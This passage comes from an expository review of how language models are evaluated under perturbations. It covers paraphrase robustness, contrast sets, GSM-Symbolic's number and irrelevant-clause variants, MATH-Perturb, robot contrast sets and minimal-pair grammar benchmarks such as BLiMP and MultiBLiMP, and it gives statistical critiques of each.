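*Activation patching* tests whether a layer carries the harmful difference. The researchers reran the edited problem but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for the tokens that differed with those from the original problem. If this restored the right answer, the damage was passing through that layer. Patching a single layer could reverse 43 of 60 flips in Llama, three of 60 in Mistral and none of 60 in Qwen. So most of Llama's failures pass through identifiable layers, while those of the other two models seem to be spread more widely.

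This shows where the effect of an edit travels but not why a new name causes arithmetic errors. Adding a correction to the activations at chosen layers fixed only 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. These rates need a control, because random changes of the same size might also correct some wrong answers.

### Different words or different sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both vocabulary and grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately on 23 models. For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms throughout each item. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, and the same model applied one grammatical change, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one.

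| Test | Average fall, new words | Average fall, new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with answers found in a passage) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (clinical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language, but their own example gives reason to doubt this. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The lexical version replaces it with "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Someone who knew the theory might well hesitate, because the edit has removed the term that the question tests.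 The paper reports no human check of whether the rewritten items kept their meaning.

Better-controlled synonyms seem to do far less harm. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on the lexical version of MMLU, but only 0.8 points on average across six tests when Brittlebench replaced words. Human raters scored Brittlebench's paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 98% of their ratings. The two figures cover different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that synonym quality matters a great deal. The lexical and syntactic versions also differ in how much they change, because the lexical one alters many words and the syntactic one alters only the main clause of a sentence, and only where a suitable rule applies.

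On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when the wording changed (*r* = 0.84 between size and loss), but on the other two tests they lost less. The MMLU result may partly be due to the smallest models having little accuracy to lose. The smallest scored 13.3% on the original questions, and another small one scored 25.7%.

The rankings on MMLU hardly changed, even though nearly every model lost accuracy. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that change order, was 0.98 for the lexical version. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so only two or three had swapped. By Brittlebench's standard, this would still be a changed ranking. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so about 9 to 16 pairs had swapped.

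### Models that reason before answering

No published study on the scale of Brittlebench appears to have tested models released in 2026 with full reasoning. The commercial models in Brittlebench date from 2025. In a follow-up, Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, which reduced the loss caused by the three most damaging word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The benefit was statistically significant but small, and asking a model to write out its steps isn't the same as running it at its highest reasoning setting.

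*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with reasoning switched off and at high effort. The test used only 100 questions per dataset, so it could detect only a large difference between the two settings. In the same study, step-by-step reasoning raised the older GPT-4o's accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered it to 70%.

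Reasoning has also had mixed effects on models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the instructions and found that turning on reasoning made scores more stable for GPT-5.1 but less stable for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These scores have no simple answer key, so the result is more about consistency than accuracy.

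The available tests on hard maths have too few problems to show whether paraphrasing affects accuracy. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The accuracy of the reasoning model K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a net loss of one problem. The smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80% to 70%, a net loss of three, which could also be chance.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used more prompts and found that paraphrasing them didn't reliably change the models' choices. It asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, ran each of the remaining 262 four times, and calculated clustered confidence intervals. However, the models ran at their lowest thinking setting,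 and the questions tested their priorities rather than their accuracy.

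## Texts changed so that the right answer changes

The edits in the previous section's tests are meant to keep the right answer the same, so those tests can easily miss a model that ignores the details of a question. Edits that change the right answer take more care, because somebody has to work out the new answer.

### Contrast sets

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between regions is its *decision boundary*. Ordinary test questions can lie far from this border, so a model may answer them correctly even if its border is in the wrong place. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing models near the border. A *contrast set* is a small group of edited versions of one test item, most of which have a different right answer from the original.

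In MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" puts the selection before the progression. Replacing the single word "once" with "before" reverses the order. Many edits are larger. Turning a negative film review into a positive one took several new phrases, so a failure on that pair wouldn't show which phrase the model had handled wrongly.

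Models can often do well on standard test sets by using shortcuts that such edits expose. In the reading test DROP, 2 is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many", and when a question asks which event came first, the events usually happened in the order the text mentions them. Collecting more questions in the same way would reproduce these patterns.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and in most cases the datasets' creators did the editing. They edited without seeing a model's answers, so that the changes wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. The table gives results for BERT and other strong models of the time, in percent on each dataset's usual measure. *Consistency* is the share of items for which the model got the original and every edited version right.

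| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two photographs?) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES (which event came first?) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English (which word does a phrase belong to?) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
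| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (whom or what does a phrase refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO (how often or how long things happen) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

In five of the datasets, each item has one edit, so consistency is the same as pair accuracy. BoolQ has nearly five edits per item, which makes a high consistency score harder to achieve.

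The edited questions might be harder, so the researchers answered some that they hadn't edited themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Added difficulty could therefore explain almost half of the model's 15-point fall on Quoref, but little of its fall on IMDb. The researchers didn't report this check for DROP or MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most.

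The scores also indicate what kind of mistake the models made. Suppose a task has two possible answers and every edit reverses the right one. A model that gives the same answer to both inputs then gets exactly one of them right. If its accuracy is *a* on the originals and *b* on the edits, and its consistency is *c*, then

share of pairs with exactly one right answer = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

For the film reviews this comes to 22%, which accounts for essentially all the pairs that BERT failed. It almost never got both reviews wrong, so its failures were nearly all failures to change its answer. (The estimate assumes that the reviews chosen for editing were about as easy as the rest of the test.)

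The same calculation gives 76% for UD English, where a program has to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The program usually attached both phrases to the same word, although it scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis. These models are long out of date, but the calculation works for any suite that reports all three scores.

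### Training on edited pairs

If a model fails to react to such edits, one remedy is to train it on them. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of film reviews, changing no more of the text than necessary. They then trained classifiers on the originals and the rewrites together. Researchers call this combined dataset *counterfactually augmented data*.

The method is meant to remove misleading clues. If most training reviews that mention "horror" are negative, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of a negative review. When workers add a rewrite of each of these reviews that reverses its verdict but keeps the word, "horror" appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps to predict them. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the rewrites, and those trained only on the rewrites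 did badly on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and relied less on clues such as genre.

The weakness of pairing is that it cancels every clue the editors leave unchanged, including the useful ones. In the invented review "A dull film, and my friend left early", a worker changes only "dull" to "thrilling". The friend's departure is weak evidence that the film is bad, but it now appears once with each label, so the classifier learns to disregard it.

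In 2022, Joshi and He studied training on pairs of original and edited texts, using a simplified mathematical model and experiments on two crowdsourced datasets. They found that the edited features were useful, but that training on the pairs could stop a model from learning other useful features and even strengthen some misleading correlations. When the edits covered too few kinds of change, the trained model could fail to generalise to texts from other sources. A tester who used only the same kinds of edits would see an improvement and miss this loss.

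### Training a model to ignore too much

Training on answer-preserving edits carries the opposite risk. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same answer to every input within some distance ε of a training example *x*. If another input *x*′ within that distance has a different right answer, a model that meets this requirement must get either *x* or *x*′ wrong. The developer can avoid this only by keeping ε smaller than the distance from *x* to the nearest input with a different right answer, and that distance varies from one example to the next.

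A very short edit to a text can change the right answer. "The mushrooms are edible" and "The mushrooms are inedible" differ by two letters, fewer than many harmless typos would change. A developer who trains a model on texts with randomly deleted words, all keeping their old labels, will sometimes delete "not" and train the model to ignore the word.

The experiments on this problem used pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers, described at the start, had already shown the effect. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues extended the attack to models with certified robustness. They found edits within the certified limit that made people see a different digit, so the certified answer was wrong. The logical conflict also applies to text, though results on digits can't show how much accuracy a language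 model would lose.

### New numbers in old maths problems

Changing the numbers in a maths problem is an easy way to make pairs of problems with different answers, because a program can calculate the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, turned 100 problems from the grade-school maths test GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each. A model that had memorised the original problems should do worse on the variants.

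In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and buys a tube of balls that brings the total to 62. The answer is 14, the number of balls in the tube. The template fills in new numbers that still add up, and can also replace the words "Sophie" and "nephew". The researchers tested changes to the numbers and to the words, separately and together. The table gives accuracy in percent for four open-weight models.

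| Model | Original 100 | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing the names slightly raised average accuracy, so the frequent flips Han and colleagues found after changing names must either cancel out or depend on their set-up. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy for two of the four models. Phi-3-medium's accuracy rose 2.8 points with new names, did not change with new numbers and fell 6.5 points with both, an interaction of −9.3 points. GPT-4o, the strongest model without special training in reasoning, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants.

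Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that performance drops for all models and suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Their own figures don't fully support the first claim, since Llama-3-8B did slightly better on the variants than on the 100 originals. They report a 1.3-point drop for it only because they use a higher baseline, apparently its score on all of GSM8K.

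Objections to the statistics appeared within weeks of the paper's first release in October 2024, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024). Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later re-ran 20 of the open-weight models. To allow for variants that share a template, they fitted a model that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

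log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*V* + *u*

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u* is the adjustment for the template. A negative β means variants are harder than originals built on the same template. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in β by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20 models, even before any correction for running 20 tests.

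Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had tried to keep the ranges similar. In Sophie's problem, for example, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template draws totals from 100 upwards and answers from 85 upwards. They measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of those in each problem, so that every extra digit adds about one. When they included this sum in the formula, the difference between variants and originals was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models.

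This weakens the case for memorisation but doesn't refute it. There were only 100 original problems, so a real loss of three or four percentage points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues themselves found no better explanation than learnt patterns. The models they tested all have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), and none is recent.

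### Clauses that should make no difference

The most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic* comes from a different edit, which adds a clause that does not change the right answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the set of problems edited this way, called GSM-NoOp, accuracy fell by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

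Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Llama-3-8B's score barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.6%, but the weaker Mistral-7B's rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mistral may have done better by copying the steps of the solved examples, in which case a high score on this version is also poor evidence of reasoning.

Apple didn't release GSM-NoOp, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, made its own version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause to add to each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. On these, accuracy fell by about as much as in Apple's study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his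 score. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so its improvement must come from the choice of clauses rather than progress in the model. Many of the original errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of an unclear question. However, 117 problems are too few to rule out an accuracy loss of several points. Also, if language models share a tendency to treat such clauses as relevant, a model acting as judge would reject the clauses that cause mistakes. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the accuracy loss was still near zero, but settling the question would require people to judge the clauses.

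Small reasoning models still seem vulnerable to irrelevant details. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested models on maths problems in Bangla with such details added. Ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters lost up to 41 points, while reasoning models of similar size lost 14 to 20 despite writing five times as much text.

Errors in the answer key can also look like failures of reasoning. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a GSM8K problem that a model got wrong every time with three different methods, answering about 162 instead of 342, and takes this as support for the pattern-matching view. In the problem, Pat wants to fill a flower bed 111 feet long. She has 17 flowers and can buy more for $6 each. The flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. The answer in the key assumes 1.5 feet per plant, so 74 plants fit and Pat buys 57 for $342. But arguably the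 more natural reading is that the gap comes on top of the flower's own width. Each plant then needs 2.5 feet, so 44 fit and Pat buys 27 for $162, which matches the model's answer.

### Edits that break the method

Changing only the numbers in a math problem changes the answer but not the method, so a model could learn the method by rote and still pass. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, both with new answers. The original method still works for the simple version but not for the hard one. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits, keeping them as small as they could, and other annotators checked the answers.

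One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table were sitting in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter therefore has to be the one in the middle, which is true of 20 of the 720 possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

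| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple version works as a matched control because it also changes the text and the answer. It barely changed the accuracy of the two reasoning models at the top of the table, so unfamiliar problems alone did not make them fail. MetaMath-13B's accuracy, however, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after a simple edit to problems from the public training set, while it went from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set, as one would expect if the model had memorised its training problems.

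The fall in the last column is harder to interpret, because the hard versions require more advanced mathematics and people would presumably do worse on them too. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the models' mistakes and judged how many came from applying the old method or assumptions where they no longer held. They attributed 8 of 20 mistakes to this for o1-mini (40%) and 5 of 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (25%).

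In a further test, models also saw the original problem and its solution. This corrected 24% to 40% of large commercial models' errors on the hard versions, but it also caused them to miss other problems they had solved without help. Most models gained less than 5 points overall.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current reasoning models. *MATH-Perturb* also has only two degrees of change, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes, so it can't show how far a problem must differ from a familiar one before a model fails.

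### Contrast sets for robots

Editing an existing test item is especially useful when making a new one takes a lot of work. To test a robot that follows spoken or written instructions, someone has to move real objects into place before each trial. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) measured how much testing they could do for a given amount of this work, which they counted as the distance in metres that objects had to move. A *policy* is the program that turns instructions and camera images into movements.

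The researchers first used a simulated arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. Two edits changed the instruction, by swapping the two blocks it named or reversing a direction. Two others moved a block. All four changed what the robot should do. An ordinary test of 250 unrelated tasks required 281 metres of movement. With the same amount of movement, they could run about 380 trials with all four edits, and the average score stayed close to the ordinary test's.

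The edits also showed that the policy did much worse when the direction was reversed, which the average had hidden. When told to push a block left instead of right, it kept pushing right, so it had failed to respond to a word that determined the task.

The researchers then tested a real wheeled robot in a mock studio flat, with five arrangements of furniture. A new arrangement took an average of 8.8 metres of movement, while four edited trials based on an existing one took about 1 metre in total. Some edits changed the robot's goal, and others should have made no difference. After one rewording that left the right answer unchanged, the robot's average progress fell from 100% to 33%, though each figure comes from only three runs.

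Contrast sets save effort, but the extra trials carry less information than the same number of new tasks. The 20 edited trials in the flat come from the same five arrangements, so they can't show how the robot would cope with a sixth. The close match in the simulator also depended on the mixture of edits. Changing only the instructions underestimated the ordinary score, and moving only the blocks overestimated it. The two errors partly cancelled, which might not happen with another policy. Contrast sets therefore seem better suited to finding specific weaknesses with little effort than to replacing a broad sample of tasks.

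## Pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Testers can check a language model's grammar without asking it a question, by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences, one that follows a rule and one that breaks it. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Contrast sets score each input separately, but this test scores only the comparison, so a model that preferred sentences at random would pass about half the pairs.

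### Scoring a pair by probability

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. (It really works with tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) The probability of a sentence is the product of these probabilities, which becomes a sum when the tester uses logarithms:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(word | the words before it)

In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the verb has to agree with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. The table compares this sentence with the ungrammatical version, using invented values for the natural logarithms.

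| Verb | "The keys to the cabinet" | Verb | "rusty" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | −21.0 | −2.3 | −7.0 | −30.3 |
| is | −21.0 | −1.9 | −7.8 | −30.7 |

The model passes because −30.3 is higher than −30.7, which makes the grammatical sentence e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as probable as the other. But at the verb, the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and it passes only because "rusty" is more probable after "are". Comparing the probabilities at the verb alone tests whether the model would choose the right one. This works only if the sentences are identical up to the verb.

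### From Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Their small model gave the higher probability to the form that the writer had not used only 6.78% of the time. But most of the sentences were easy. A network that they trained to predict the verb's number was wrong just 4.2% of the time, even when its input was only the common nouns before the verb.

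The hard sentences contain *attractors*, nouns like "cabinet" that come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. With one attractor, the small model was wrong 32.6% of the time, and a Google model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters was still wrong 28.5% of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to master agreement, but results from later models have overturned this.

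*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 grammatical contrasts in 12 areas of English, with 1,000 pairs for each contrast. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items labelled with grammatical and semantic features. Twenty people judged five pairs for each contrast. The majority chose the sentence meant to be grammatical in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time.

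The next table gives accuracy in percent for individual people, for GPT-2, and for a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences.

| Area | Example (grammatical / ungrammatical) | Five-word counts | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
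| Whom a pronoun refers to | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Words followed by "to" | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| "This" and "these" | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Omitted words | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 36.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| "What" and "that" clauses | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
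| Irregular verbs | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantities | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
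| All | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 came close to people on agreement but fell about 15 points short of them on quantities and on the limits on questions. Accuracy also varied within single areas. An attractor lowered GPT-2's accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 22 points. In the "what" and "that" clauses, all the models more or less succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence had an extra object, but failed when it lacked a necessary one, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find". Warstadt and colleagues therefore doubt that the models had learned the general rule.

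They also compared scoring whole sentences with scoring only the deciding word. The two methods gave similar averages, but one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement with whole-sentence scoring, probably because the probabilities of the words after the verb often outweighed the higher probability it gave the correct verb.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates because they often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already answered the first point by arguing that if both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, the difference between them still comes from the grammar. The lack of variety remains a limitation, as it is for CheckList's templates.

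### Agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) presents 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement between a subject and its verb or participle in number, person or gender. The grammatical sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the grammatical role of each word. A program finds the subject and verb, then replaces the verb with a form that doesn't agree with the subject.

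Some sentences are correct even though the subject and verb don't match. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so a pair that treats the singular verb as an error would penalize a model for preferring a correct and more common sentence. The researchers therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched. When a plural subject came before its verb, the verb was plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. They discarded a type of agreement if its rate was significantly below 90%, but kept it if the evidence was unclear. In 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement was significantly above 90%, so some pairs in those languages may contain two correct sentences. The researchers checked only samples by hand.

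The table gives average accuracy in percent, with languages grouped by how common they are in web text.

| Model | Rarest 60% | Middle 30% | Commonest 10% | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |

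The English scores contradict the pessimistic view from 2016. The three non-chat models learned mainly by predicting the next word. The researchers chose a balance of easy and hard sentences, with and without attractors.

The low scores in rare languages seem to reflect a shortage of training text more than the difficulty of the rules. Small models with 125 million parameters, each trained on a single language, averaged 93.8% across 70 languages. Llama-3-70B scored 92.6% on the same languages and Gemma-3-27B 93.2%. Training a model for conversation lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average across the 42 models tested. Chat models normally receive text in a special format, but using that format for the Gemma chat models didn't help.

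Models that score well on agreement can do worse on other rules. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that usually need a negative or a question. Six models averaged 66.7% on these pairs in Icelandic, compared with 86.4% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs. In Slovak, they averaged 80.7% on polarity items and 90.3% on MultiBLiMP. The Icelandic figure comes from only 47 pairs, of which one model, EuroLLM-9B, got three right. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple", cites scores as low as 17% on Japanese pairs that depend on distant words. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so scores this low suggest that something other than the rule consistently led models to favour the ungrammatical sentence.

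### What sentence probability measures

A sentence's probability depends on its grammar, but also on its length, how common its words are and how likely anyone is to say such a thing. Pairing removes these other influences only if both sentences match on them. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one, a mismatch that a reader would miss. Matched control edits could help separate this effect from grammar.

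Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out mathematically when the comparison works. They treat a sentence as the result of a message *m*, which someone wants to express, and a variable *g*, which is 1 if the person follows the grammar and 0 if they make an error:

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*

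If errors are rare, with probability ε, and the two sentences in a pair express the same message, this simplifies to

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + constant

Subtracting one line from the other removes the effect of the message and leaves only the penalty for the error. Suppose that penalty is 7. An everyday message might have log probabilities of −30 for the grammatical sentence and −37 for the ungrammatical one, while a strange message might have −45 and −52. The model passes both pairs, yet it gives the ungrammatical everyday sentence (−37) a higher probability than the grammatical strange one (−45).

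Two sentences that differ by a single letter can still convey different messages. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The ungrammatical sentence looks like an error for "The moon emerges", and people talk about one moon far more often than several. Comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges" is a fairer test because both sentences are about several moons.

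Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the meanings differed more. The difference in log-probability also correlated with the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. In English this second correlation was weaker for poorly matched pairs, but the much smaller Chinese dataset showed no clear pattern.

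Hu and colleagues' third prediction concerns whether the method is fair. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, and that if probability reveals knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues predicted that no good threshold would exist, because the messages that sentences convey vary so much in probability. They pooled the English sentences and calculated the chance that a random grammatical sentence would score higher than a random ungrammatical one. That chance never exceeded 75%, while the same models passed about 80% of matched pairs.

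They also tried to correct for length and word frequency. One of the two best corrections was the *syntactic log-odds ratio*, which averages over a sentence's *N* tokens:

score = (1/*N*) Σ [log P(token | earlier tokens) − log P(token)]

The second term is higher for common tokens, so subtracting it reduces their advantage. The formula can't correct for an unlikely message. The 75% ceiling includes this score.

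The poor separation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. People's ratings of single sentences aren't a pure measure of grammar either, because they depend partly on plausibility. But Leivada and colleagues are still partly right about the comparison with people, because success on matched pairs doesn't show that a model could judge a single sentence as a person can.

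### Sentences placed before the pair

Most of these tests present each sentence on its own, although models usually process sentences within longer texts. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put the same text, up to 1,000 tokens long, before both sentences of a pair. They tested GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family.

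Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia had no significant effect on accuracy, however many there were. Grammatical sentences of the same type as the test pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences that broke the same rule lowered it sharply, by more than 70 points for the largest model when they filled over 700 tokens. Sentences that broke other rules lowered that model's accuracy by at most about 20 points. Shared words and similar sentence structure explained little of these changes.

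The model that lost 70 points must still have been sensitive to the rule, because it came to prefer sentences that broke it. The results suggest that models continue the pattern of the preceding text, including its errors. A score on isolated pairs is therefore weak evidence of what a model will prefer after a long passage that repeats one mistake.

### Asking the model instead

A tester could ask the model which sentence is better instead of measuring probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on 735 grammar pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They measured the probability of each sentence, asked the model about each one separately, and asked it to choose between the two. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions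 of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Models that did better than chance when prompted were more accurate at choosing between two sentences than at judging one at a time. To answer such a question, a model must interpret "a good sentence" and connect its judgment to a label such as "1" or "2". A wrong answer can come from difficulty with the question, so Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompt doesn't prove a gap in grammatical knowledge.

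This disadvantage has shrunk as models have grown. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cites evidence that sufficiently large models can do slightly better when asked. In its own experiments, asking could also be more reliable for sentences in a style the model would rarely produce. This may be because an unusual style lowers a sentence's probability without making it ungrammatical. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested implied meaning instead of grammar, prompts generally worked better than probabilities, but no prompt wording was consistently best.

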